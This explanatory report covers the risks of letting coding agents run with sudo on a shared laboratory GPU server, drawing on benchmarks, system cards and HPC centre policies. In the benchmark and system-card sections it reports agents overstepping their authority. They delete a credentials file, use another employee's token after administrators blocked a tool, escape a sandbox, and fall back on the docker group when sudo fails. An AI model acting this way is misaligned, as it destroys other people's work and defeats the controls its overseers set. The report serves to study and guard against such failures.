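Root access matters least when an agent deletes its own user's files. If a student's agent runs `sudo rm -rf ~`, her shell expands `~` to her home directory before sudo starts, so the command deletes that directory, which she could have done without sudo. In a shell already running as root, `~` normally means root's home directory, so the same command may leave hers intact.

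Root access matters much more when the path is in a shared directory. Guillemot wanted to clear out `/tmp`, which on the laboratory's server holds temporary files from all ten people. Linux normally lets users delete only their own files there, but root can delete anyone's. An agent with root could destroy a colleague's intermediate results even if its script deleted nothing outside `/tmp`. Job schedulers also tend to let ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, so an agent that guesses a name wrong usually gets an error unless it has administrator rights.

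Root access would also have let the agent search for tokens in colleagues' private files on the local disks and in the environment variables of their running programs, where tokens are often stored.

Changes to the operating system need root from the start. If an agent repeated Shlegeris's upgrade on the server, the reboot would end the colleague's training run. If the server then failed to start, the administrator couldn't repair it over the usual remote login and would have to work at the machine itself or through a separate management connection.

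There is one unverified report of an agent destroying an operating system because it used the wrong path. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how Google's coding agent Antigravity ran a clean-up on the top level of a Windows drive instead of a project folder. The user reported losing essential Windows files and the main user profile. The excerpt doesn't show which privileges the agent had.

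Running as root also removes the warning that permission errors provide. In Wolak's case, thousands of these errors showed that the command had gone outside the user's own files. A person watching the output could have intervened, or a harness could have stopped the agent after repeated errors. If the agent had been root, those deletions would have succeeded without any message, because `rm` prints nothing when it deletes a file successfully.

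## How reliable are agents that run privileged commands?

The laboratory would need three figures to judge the risk of such accidents on its own server: how often an agent completes its task, how often it takes a harmful or unauthorised step, and how severe the harm is. Root access mostly affects severity. A high completion rate is weak evidence about the other two, since an agent can finish its task and still delete something important along the way.

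### Completed tasks that still do damage

Benchmarks of coding ability usually score only whether the agent completed the task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both completion and unauthorised steps in the same runs. One scenario is a casual request to tidy up a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and `.env.old`, which looks like an outdated settings file but holds the only copy of a live system's credentials. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files and still passed the completion test because the rubbish was gone. Three of the four agent products in the study deleted the credentials.

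The study ran these products with three models in common: Sonnet 4.6 and two from Chinese developers, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-4.6. The last three columns show the share of runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.9% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 71.6% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
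| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 73.5% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 74.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

These products complete tasks at almost the same rate. With Sonnet 4.6, though, Claude Code overstepped about 25 times as often as OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Asking doesn't seem to have reduced the number of tasks OpenHands completed, although the results exclude its runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is.

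The tasks an agent can complete reliably are also much shorter than those it can complete some of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%, so it fails about one in five tasks that would take a person three hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

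METR's time horizons don't show what happened in failed runs. An agent that fails to write a script usually leaves the machine unchanged. But if an agent removes the old GPU driver and then can't install the new one, all ten people lose access to the GPUs.

### How often agents overstep on harmless requests

Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of SSH keys. They planted traps in each scenario, such as the backup of credentials, and counted a run as overeager if the agent triggered at least one. An agent could complete every task without triggering any. They tested each scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour, and kept it only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps than the reckless one.

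Across about 7,500 runs of the 500 final scenarios, covering 15 combinations of product and model, the average overeager rate was 10.8%. The researchers built each scenario around a temptation and ran the agents with their permission checks disabled, so this rate doesn't measure how often everyday requests go wrong. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the automatic scoring rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from a single category.

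The wording of the request also affected the overeager rate. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. Removing that statement raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. They conclude that the agent was matching the text of the statement and not working out the limits for itself.

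The size of this effect is uncertain. In the larger set, where file layout and other features also varied, the rise with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Results in the small set also changed with the random seed. MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of the runs without a statement under one seed and 6.6% under another. Telling the agent what it may touch probably helps, but a student who asks for a working environment will rarely think to list everything on the server that the agent should leave alone.

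Few other studies measure this behaviour. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only one paper in this category, the study by Qu and colleagues. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs, with rates that differed almost twelvefold between combinations of agent and model. By design, *SNARE* devoted more runs to the scenarios that most often produced the behaviour, so the 19.51% shows how readily a search can find overstepping and would overstate how often an ordinary user encounters it.

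### Destructive actions in developers' own tests

Overstepping can be as minor as reading a file, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a more direct test for destructive actions. Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had acted destructively without adequate authorisation, for instance by deleting files, changing a live database or bypassing Git's automatic checks. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had different models continue for up to eight actions. Another model, Opus 4.7, simulated the response to most commands and rated the models' behaviour.

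Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as the earlier Mythos Preview, and both did so more often than Opus 4.8. But when Mythos 5 did act destructively, the effects tended to reach further than with either of the other models, for instance into shared databases instead of local code. On a shared machine, the additional damage falls on other people.

Anthropic calls destructive behaviour rare in absolute terms and says it flagged only 1–2% of sessions. It is unclear from the wording whether these were everyday sessions or the replayed ones, which started at a point where a model had already gone wrong once. If the figure applied to everyday work, and the laboratory's ten people ran a total of 50 sessions a day, Anthropic's test would flag one every day or two. The rate of serious accidents would still be unknown, because a flagged action could be as minor as a skipped Git check.

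Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the boundaries it has been given. The announcement gives no rate, so a research group can't use it to estimate its own risk.

OpenAI tests its models for accidental deletion of data. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi reads the results as a fall of about two-thirds in incidents since GPT-5.2-Codex, with recovery now possible about half the time. It is useful to have separate figures for frequency and severity, because a deletion the user can undo does far less harm than a permanent one. thezvi still considers the improvement too small for users to stop worrying when they ask for deletions.

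None of these tests gives a rate for agents using sudo on a shared machine. Qu and colleagues include running a command with sudo in their catalogue of actions, but don't report it separately in their main results. Anthropic's simulated sessions had no other users whose jobs a reboot could end. The percentages are also per run or session, which can contain from a few commands to hundreds, so they can't be converted to a rate per command.

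### How small error rates add up

The laboratory can still work out what a given rate would mean. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one command in 10,000 does harm, and that the agents of all ten people together run 2,000 commands a day. If each command carries the same chance *p* of harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful step in *n* commands is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

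With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 2,000, the chance of at least one harmful command in a single day is about 18%. Over 30 days the agents run 60,000 commands, and the chance rises to 99.8%. The group should expect about six harmful commands in that month, even though 99.99% of commands are harmless.

| Assumed rate of harmful commands | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
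|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 6% |

To keep the monthly chance of harm below 1%, the rate of harmful commands would have to be lower than about one in six million. Nobody could confirm such a rate by watching the agents for a few weeks. Ruling out even a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive commands without harm, which is 15 days of use.

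The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an extreme case from an internal security exercise, where Claude followed the same malicious prompt in 24 of 25 attempts. Different models can share weaknesses too. Qu and colleagues broke down eleven combinations of product and model by type of overstepping. In nine of them, the same core problems, including excessive clean-ups and unrequested configuration changes, were among the most common, whichever model was running.

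Suppose the server's disk fills up and all ten people ask their agents to free space. If the model misjudges which files in `/tmp` are safe to delete, all ten agents may delete the same kind of file. At the illustrative rate, harmful steps might then come in bursts of 20 instead of one at a time. The average would still be six a month, but the chance of any harm in a given month would fall from 99.8% to about 26%, and the months with harm would be much worse.

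Repeated mistakes also make an average rate misleading for any particular machine. If the harmful step happened only on servers with an unusual arrangement of bind mounts, and one server in ten had it, an average of one in 10,000 would mean one in 1,000 on those servers and none on the rest. A group whose server has this arrangement would face an 86% chance of harm on the first day.

A long record of harmless commands is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. After its agents have run 30,000 commands to install Python libraries without causing harm, the laboratory knows quite a lot about how they do that task but very little about how they would upgrade a GPU driver.

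### Do better models reduce the risk?

With the same access, an agent that takes harmful steps less often does less damage, and several recent models have improved. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. OpenAI's deletion results and the Opus 5.5 announcement also suggest improvement. Cutting the illustrative rate to a tenth would lower the monthly chance of an accident from near certainty to 45%.

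Progress has been uneven, however. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as its most capable model to date, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on the test of destructive actions. A group that switches to a more capable model can't assume it will also be more careful with other people's files.

Agents also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change but found that the machine's administrators had blocked GitHub's command-line tool for security reasons. It found another employee's token and used it to submit the change, after describing this in its reasoning text as "ethically questionable". A better understanding of whose token it was would not necessarily have stopped it.

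Better models may also increase the risk. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants that access routinely, and its developers are more productive as a result.

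A more capable model can also widen an agent's practical access even when the administrator has changed nothing, because it may find routes that nobody thought to close. According to Anthropic, stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic's own models have left a sandbox to finish a task. The Codex agent that used the `docker` group when sudo failed did something similar, where a weaker agent might have reported the failure.

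According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Harmful actions were rarer, but the model could do more damage when it took one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the same summary, adds that capable models choose methods that are harder for people to follow, and that people have an incentive to supervise them less.

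Whether the risk rises or falls therefore depends largely on how people use the improved agent. Suppose the student gets a new model that takes a tenth as many harmful steps per command. She starts letting it run overnight, so it issues five times as many commands. The administrator also gives it sudo, so a typical mistake now affects all ten people instead of one. The expected damage is now 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5 times what it was with the old model, whereas without sudo it would have been half.

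Developers' general safety ratings aren't enough for a laboratory to judge how reliably an agent runs privileged commands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but that rating concerns events far larger than a lost dataset or a deleted data disk. Before this rating, Anthropic had become less certain about its assessment of earlier models after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

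## What can one user's agent do to everyone else on the machine, and what do research centres allow?

Many of the commands that harm other users are routine maintenance. Restarting a service or upgrading a driver on a personal computer interrupts only the person who wanted it, but on the laboratory's server it can interrupt all ten people.

### Restarting services under running containers

Suppose the student's container can't find the GPUs. Her agent changes the Docker daemon's configuration and restarts the daemon with sudo to apply the change. By default, the daemon shuts down every running container when it terminates, according to Docker's *Live restore*. If the colleague's training run is in a container, he loses all progress since its last checkpoint (the saved state from which a run can resume). With a checkpoint every six hours, he could lose up to 24 GPU-hours across his four GPUs.

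An administrator can turn on Docker's live restore option, which keeps containers running while the daemon is down. But Docker supports it only across minor updates, and it may fail if the daemon's options have changed. An agent that restarts the daemon has often just changed an option. If the new daemon can't reconnect to the old containers, it can't manage them, and somebody has to stop them by hand.

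A container can also lose its GPUs while Docker's daemon keeps running. Many software packages run `systemctl daemon-reload` when they install a service. This command makes systemd, the program that manages a Linux machine's background services, reread its configuration. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* explains that on some systems it also updates the control groups of running containers. NVIDIA's older way of attaching GPUs changes those control groups without notifying the software that runs the container, so the update can remove the container's access to its GPUs. The training program then fails with an "Unknown Error", and somebody has to delete the container and start it again.

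One of NVIDIA's workarounds is to change a Docker setting and restart Docker. An agent that does this to protect one container may stop all the others. NVIDIA's other workarounds take effect only when a container starts, so they can't protect a run already in progress.

### Upgrading the GPU driver during other people's jobs

NVIDIA's driver consists of a kernel module and a set of shared libraries that programs load when they start. An upgrade replaces the files on disk, but the old module stays in memory until somebody unloads it or reboots. Until then, newly started programs load the new libraries, which don't match the old module. Exxact, which sells GPU servers, describes the resulting "Driver/library version mismatch" error in its *GPU Troubleshooting Guide*.

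Programs that were already running usually continue because they loaded the old libraries, but the error still disrupts a shared machine. In *How to prevent API mismatch*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the operator of two servers with four GPUs each complained of repeatedly having to ask all users to stop computing. The operator saw no connection with system updates, but someone replied that a full update always includes the driver if a newer version is available, and suggested excluding the driver from updates. The student's agent could accidentally cause the same problem by upgrading all the system's software, as Shlegeris's agent did.

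Driver updates can also break programs that are already running. *Loaded previous kernel module breaks during upgrade*, an Ubuntu Linux bug report on Launchpad, describes an automatic driver update that broke GPU programs on 15 machines with five different hardware configurations. Programs already using the GPUs got stuck, new ones failed, and the GPUs stayed unusable until a reboot. The user who reported the bug had seen running programs survive about ten earlier upgrades. Nobody had confirmed the bug, but the range of hardware makes a fault in one machine an unlikely explanation.

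A job that keeps running through the upgrade can still fail later. If the colleague's script starts a separate program each night to evaluate his model, that program loads the new library and fails because of the mismatch.

The student's own script is also a new program, so it fails and the agent looks for a remedy. The usual remedy, apart from a reboot, is to unload the old module, which works only when no program is using the GPUs. *NVML*, a personal note on GitHub, recommends finding the processes that hold the GPUs and killing them. Similarly, an NVIDIA installer message quoted in the forum thread *NVIDIA 384.59 Linux driver released along with 375.82* (2017) tells the user to exit any programs that may be using the GPU. This advice is sensible on a machine with one user, but on the laboratory's server an agent with root would find the colleague's run among the processes holding the GPUs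 and could kill it.

Killing processes by name carries the same risk. Under the student's ordinary account, `pkill python` stops only her own Python programs, because the kernel blocks attempts to stop anyone else's. With sudo, it stops everyone's, including training runs and notebook servers. The agent might add sudo just because the first attempt printed "Operation not permitted". A more specific name may not help much, since several people in a research group may call their script `train.py`.

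### Deleting other people's images and filling the disk

Docker generally removes images, containers and volumes only when somebody asks, so they accumulate on the server's disk. To clear them, an agent is likely to use `docker system prune`, which works on the whole host. According to Docker, it removes:

- all stopped containers;
- all networks that no container uses;
- images that have no name and that no container uses;
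- the unused build cache, which speeds up later builds.

With `-a`, the command also removes every other image that no container uses. Docker prompts for confirmation first, but `-f` skips the prompt, and an unattended agent has good reason to add that flag.

The standard daemon doesn't record who created an image or container. "Unused" therefore means that no container uses the item now, even if a colleague will want it tomorrow. Suppose a colleague stopped his container on Wednesday to free its GPUs and planned to resume on Friday. The clean-up deletes the container and anything he installed or saved in its writable layer. With `-a`, it also deletes his image, because no container uses it any more. He may be able to rebuild the image, but not necessarily with the same library versions.

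Volumes have more protection. Docker never removes them automatically, and `docker system prune` leaves them alone unless the user adds an option. According to Docker's reference manual, `docker volume prune` by default removes only unused anonymous (unnamed) volumes. Docker's pruning guide still describes the behaviour of older versions, in which the command removes all unused volumes. The command can therefore delete a colleague's unused named volume on a server that nobody has updated for years, even though it would keep that volume on a new installation.

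An agent that leaves everything in place can fill the system disk, where Docker stores its data in a standard Linux installation. If the agent needs 20 attempts to build a working environment and each leaves 15 GB of layers behind, that adds 300 GB. A disk quota on the student's account doesn't count this data, because the daemon writes the files as root. Once the disk is full, programs that need to write temporary files or logs there begin to fail for everyone. An agent that finds the disk full may then run the clean-up that deletes the colleague's image.

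### Overloading shared services without root

An agent with only an ordinary account can disrupt a cluster, because some parts, most obviously the login nodes, serve all users at once. According to a draft of the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, 100 or more people may be using one login node. With 100 active users, each person's share is about one processor core and 10 GB of memory, less than a recent laptop has. An agent that compiles a large program on every available core takes the shares of many other people.

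An agent's file searches can disrupt other users more than its computations. Large clusters use shared file systems, where metadata servers store each file's name, size, permissions and location. Agents often explore a directory tree with commands such as `find`, `grep -r` or `du`, which request metadata for every file they pass. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), warns that a recursive search of a large tree causes a "storm" of metadata requests and slows the file system for everyone. The agent can cause this without changing any files, and it needs only permission to list the directories.

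Large numbers of small files put a similar load on these servers. A program has to contact the metadata service every time it opens or closes a file, according to Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). NCAR recommends at most 2,000–3,000 files per directory and warns that agents can generate tens of thousands.

A cluster's scheduler is another shared service. In Slurm, a widely used scheduler, the command `squeue` gets the list of jobs from a central controller. The manual page quoted in *why are repetitive calls to squeue in slurm frown upon* warns that too many requests can slow the controller or even stop it responding, and tells users not to run the command in a loop. But a loop is the simplest way for an agent to wait for a job to finish. *Slurm operations*, from the Technical University of Denmark, says it is common for users to send many requests per second. Newer versions of Slurm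 can limit each user's request rate.

Centres differ on how often an agent may query the scheduler. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* requires agents to wait at least 15 seconds between requests. LUMI's draft bans tools that check at intervals of seconds instead of minutes, so an agent following Aalto's rule could break LUMI's. If 100 agents check every two seconds, the scheduler receives 50 requests a second, compared with about seven at 15-second intervals. According to LUMI, users have accidentally made its scheduler totally unresponsive by checking too often. LUMI has blocked users until they showed that they had corrected their tools.

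Agents can also overload the scheduler by submitting too many jobs. Aalto warns of agents that submit tens of thousands of small jobs instead of combining them in a Slurm job array. NCAR mentions loops that submit jobs without end. These jobs also use up the project's allocation of computing time, which colleagues may share.

Failed logins can affect colleagues too. According to MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, repeated failed SSH connections at MIT block the network address they came from. The first block lasts two minutes and each later one is twice as long as the last, so the tenth would last about 17 hours. An agent tends to treat a failed connection as temporary and try again, which can lock out everyone who shares the machine or its network address.

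### Exposing and deleting shared data

An agent that meets a permission error may run `chmod 777`. The three digits set permissions for the file's owner, its group and everyone else, and a 7 grants permission to read, write and execute, so the command gives all three rights to every account on the machine. NCAR warns that agents do this to make something work. If the student's agent applies it to a results directory, anyone on the machine who can reach the directory can list its files, add new ones and delete existing ones.

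Without root, the agent can change permissions only on files the student owns. With root, it could give every user access to the entire data disk, and the server would have no record of the previous permissions to restore from. Setting everyone's home directories to 777 would also lock people out, because SSH by default rejects a user's login key if others can write to their home directory.

Shared project directories let members change each other's files, so an agent can delete a colleague's data there without sudo. USC CARC's command-checking system blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's directory, even where the file permissions would allow them. NERSC advises users to copy files from shared project storage into a fresh working directory and let the agent write only there. This keeps the agent from overwriting the originals, but the agent can still read everything the user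 can.

An agent can also expose data by reading it, because what it reads goes to the model's provider and may include a colleague's unpublished results. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI research institute, limits cloud-based agents to public or made-up data unless the user's school has a contract covering more. That limit excludes most unpublished research code and results. Data can also reach other users of the same machine. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, which covers the university's clusters, warns against letting an agent put sensitive data in scratch directories that anyone can read. LUMI adds that other users may be able to see code that an agent passes directly on the command line.

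### What the centres allow

The strictest detailed rules are in the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*. It bans any workflow in which an agent repeatedly acts without individual human approval until it reaches a goal. One example is changing code, running it, evaluating the result and repeating, which is how coding agents normally work when uninterrupted. The university's summary of the policy, *Agentic AI*, permits an agent to execute commands, with restrictions, if the user explicitly reviews and approves them. Conventional machine learning is still allowed.

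NERSC's general guidance instead recommends that agents have write access only to a working directory. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* adds that users should choose manual mode and review what the agent proposes. The table compares these rules with those of other centres.

| Centre | Approval of commands | Login nodes | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | required | no heavy or sustained work | prohibited |
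| NCAR | required; no automatic mode | light use | ruled out by the approval requirement |
| NERSC | recommended, with writing limited to a working directory | users can usually start agents there, but not heavy jobs | full access only in an isolated environment |
| Kempner Institute | manual mode for first sessions; bypass mode forbidden | prohibited | allowed in batch jobs with set limits |
| Aalto University | recommended | separate login server for coding tools | advises against long sessions on the login node |
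| CWRU | not covered by its login-node rule | prohibited | not covered by its login-node rule |

Requiring approval doesn't prevent every harm in this section. In Claude Code's manual mode, read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` run without an approval prompt, according to the Kempner Institute. A recursive `grep` is read-only, so it may overload a metadata server before the user can refuse it. NCAR also provides an instruction file that forbids agents from searching at or above the shared top-level directories.

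Rules for agents can differ even on one cluster. FASRC, which runs Harvard's research clusters, asks users only to limit the number of agents on login nodes, but the Kempner Institute tells its users not to run any there. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* also requires users to start agents on a compute node the scheduler has assigned them. At MIT CSAIL, a script kills agents on the Slurm login servers.

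Several centres have become stricter. CWRU describes agents as "no longer appropriate" on login nodes, which implies it used to tolerate them. Aalto has introduced its separate server, and NERSC has begun to deploy system-wide safeguards. University of Utah CHPC's *Coding Agents* prohibits autonomous agents such as OpenClaw and allows only approved agents, which users should load from the centre's own installation. CHPC expects to make that installation mandatory. Aalto and FASRC say they may introduce automatic controls if agents become disruptive.

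Centres also disagree about whether an agent should run on the cluster. MIT CSAIL recommends running it on a laptop in almost every case and using the cluster only for jobs, which keeps the agent's searches off the shared file system. NERSC warns that an agent on a laptop that sends commands over SSH looks like the user and avoids the cluster's safeguards. It therefore prefers to have the agent run on the cluster and only the interface run on the laptop.

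### Reasons to permit and to prohibit

Centres that permit agents expect them to save researchers time. NERSC lists drafting job scripts, explaining failed jobs and cleaning up analysis code as suitable work, because the results are easy to check. Utah offers a free agent that uses a model hosted on the centre's own servers. Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI* publishes the settings and background information provided to agents on each cluster, so that they guess less about how the system works.

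A ban would also be hard to enforce, because people already use these tools and a centre can't easily detect an agent whose commands come from the user's account. It could make users less willing to report a mistake, though none of these centres has published figures that would show whether it does. Aalto asks users to tell its staff which agents they run and how, and offers to go through the logs with them if something goes wrong.

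Arizona justifies its prohibition by pointing out that agents can behave unpredictably, get around safeguards and take actions that are hard to reconstruct. Purdue notes that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them, and NERSC warns that it can cause damage much faster than a person can intervene.

The centres disagree mainly about whether technical limits can replace a person's attention. Arizona doesn't accept safeguards written only into a prompt as human oversight, which is reasonable given how often agents overstep. But unlike NERSC, it also makes no exception for an agent in a well-isolated container. NERSC has the better argument on deletions, because a read-only mount protects colleagues' files whether or not anyone is watching. Its argument is weaker on overload, because a recursive search through a read-only mount puts the same load on the metadata servers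 as any other search and can still slow the file system for everyone.

Arizona's ban prevents even careful users from running an agent through an overnight cycle of testing and repair, including when the agent stays within a small job. It can also affect people who aren't using an agent, because an ordinary script that submits jobs in response to earlier results can look much like one. Staff may stop activity that looks like an autonomous agent before they know what the user intended.

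### The user answers for the agent

The centres with detailed rules agree that the person who runs an agent is responsible for what it does. Purdue holds users accountable "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Arizona treats an agent's actions as the researcher's own, including those the agent initiated. FASRC explicitly holds users responsible for data loss and leaks, and Aalto reasons that the AI cannot be held accountable.

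The rule fits how Linux works, since the agent's commands run under the user's ID. It also gives users a reason to supervise their agents, because they can lose access. Arizona, for example, may restrict access temporarily or permanently after repeated or significant violations. But holding the user responsible doesn't restore a colleague's lost dataset, and it does little to deter a user who doesn't know that a command is dangerous. A student who has only used a laptop has little reason to suspect that a file search could slow down a supercomputer.

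### What these rules leave out on a laboratory server

Managed clusters prevent most of the damage described above by withholding root. The Kempner Institute lists attempts to use sudo as a common problem with agents. Withholding root also lets professional staff schedule disruptive work. FASRC's *Cluster Computing* announces a six-hour maintenance period each month, so users can save their work and plan around it. On the laboratory's server, an agent with sudo can upgrade the driver or restart Docker at any time, and the colleague may learn of it only when his run stops.

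The centres' written rules rely on the kernel to stop whatever the user has no right to do. If the laboratory copied NCAR's rules, they would still help with recursive searches, loose permissions and floods of files. They barely cover when to upgrade the driver, whether to restart the daemon or whose images an agent may delete, because ordinary cluster users can't do any of these things. FASRC does address the problem directly: "Never run agents with elevated privileges." Aalto gives the same advice for people's own computers.

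To follow that rule on the laboratory's server, the group would have to remove the agent's access to the Docker daemon as well as to sudo. It would then need someone to do privileged work and warn the others beforehand. University policy may not settle who does this. MIT CSAIL tells researchers to ask within their own group whether the group's servers are suitable for agents.

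## What stays behind after the agent has finished?

Taking away an agent's sudo rights doesn't undo the changes it made while it had them. Suppose the student's agent builds a working environment on Thursday, and she deletes the agent's container on Friday. Most of what the agent created is still on the server, and some of it can restart automatically.

### What deleting a container removes

According to Docker, a stopped container stays on the disk with its writable layer unless the user started it with `--rm`. Deleting the container with `docker rm` also deletes that layer, as Docker's *Storage drivers* notes, but leaves nearly everything else.

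| What the agent created | After `docker rm` | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the writable layer | gone | nothing more to do |
| The image and its layers | stays | delete the image |
| An anonymous volume | stays, unless the user adds `-v` | delete the volume |
| A named volume | stays | delete the volume by name |
| Build cache | stays | clear the builder's cache |
| A Docker network, with its firewall rules and routes | stays | delete the network |
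| Files written through a bind mount | stay on the data disk | delete them like any other file |
| Changes to the host | stay | undo each one by hand |

Anonymous volumes pile up unnoticed. When a Dockerfile declares a directory to be a volume, Docker creates a new volume for every container and names it with a long random string. Twenty trial containers can leave twenty such volumes, and the names don't show which one holds a student's results.

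A container may also come back after the student has stopped it. Under Docker's restart policy `always`, a container stopped by hand starts again when the daemon next starts, which Docker says happens at boot on Debian and Ubuntu. The policy `unless-stopped` avoids this. If the agent gave a test server two GPUs and the policy `always`, and the student then stopped it, the server would start again when the administrator rebooted the machine three weeks later. It could then take up GPU memory that a colleague was counting on.

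Changes to the host last longest because they aren't tied to any container. An agent with sudo may have installed a system package that changes everyone's default compiler, or added an SSH key that stays valid until somebody deletes it, even if the student changes her password. Scheduled jobs are the most dangerous of these leftovers. For example, an agent might set up a nightly job, running as root, that deletes checkpoints more than a week old from `/data/runs`. The job keeps running after the student graduates and the administrator closes her account. If a colleague starts storing checkpoints there a year later, the job will delete them too once they are more than a week old.

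### Why deleted files stay in an image

Deleting a file while building an image hides the file without removing it. Suppose the agent's recipe has three steps: start from an image with Python and the libraries, copy in the project folder, and run a short test. The folder contains a 2 GB dataset and a file with an access token. The test uses the token to download a private model, and the same step then deletes the dataset, the token and the model.

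| Build step | What its layer contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the existing image | Python and the libraries | 3 GB |
| Copy in the project folder | the dataset, the token and the code | 2 GB |
| Run the test, then delete | markers that hide the dataset and the token | a few kilobytes |

A container started from this image shows 3 GB of files, without the dataset or the token, but the image takes up 5 GB. Each layer records only how the file system differs from the layer below, and finished layers are read-only. Docker's description of an older storage system explains that a small "whiteout" file hides the deleted file from the container, while the original stays in its layer. The downloaded model isn't stored in the image because the agent fetched and deleted it within one step, before Docker recorded the layer.

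Anyone who gets the image gets all its layers. On the laboratory's server, that includes every member of the `docker` group. If the student uploads the image to a registry (a service that stores images for others to download), everyone with permission to download it can read the token and the dataset. A colleague who builds his own image on top of hers passes both on, probably without knowing. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) points out that no easy tool shows which files a build has added, so it is much easier to add a secret by accident than to notice it.

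The token and the dataset need different remedies. For the token, Docker's *Build secrets* recommends a secret mount, which makes the token available inside the build for a single instruction. Docker's *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv* adds that a secret mount leaves nothing in the image or its metadata. Build arguments and environment variables, by contrast, persist in the finished image. Microsoft (2025) shows that with a secret mount the image's build history contains the variable's name but not its value. Even with a secret mount, the build step can expose the token. If the test writes the token into a configuration file, the layer will contain that file, and if it prints the token, the output goes to the agent and from there to the model's provider.

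The dataset doesn't belong in the image. The agent can attach it when the container runs, and a `.dockerignore` file can keep it out of the build. When a build needs large temporary files, a multi-stage build can copy in the data and run the test in one stage, then copy only the files the student wants to keep into the final stage. The finished image has none of the first stage's layers, so people who download it can't recover the token from them. The server's build cache may still have those layers, so the token remains exposed to anyone who controls the builder.

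If a token has already reached a layer, the student should revoke it, because deleting the image from the server doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret within a day or two, but that in most cases the key still worked. A token that expires quickly helps only partly. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026) describes automated builds that publish an image before the build's own temporary token has expired, and this happens again with every new build.

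### How many published images contain secrets

Estimates of the share of container images with secrets in them range from about 1% to 77%, mostly because researchers count different things. The high figure comes from *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026), which scanned the 52,895 images that the most downloads depend on at Docker Hub, the largest public registry. TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, reported at least one secret in 76.9% of them. The researchers then checked 1,100 of the reports by hand and found only three that looked like working credentials. Most of the rest were package checksums and other system data.

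Three in 1,100 is a share of the scanner's reports, not of the images. If that rate held for all 4.9 million reports, there would be roughly 13,000 real credentials, but an estimate based on three cases is very uncertain and doesn't show how many images contain them.

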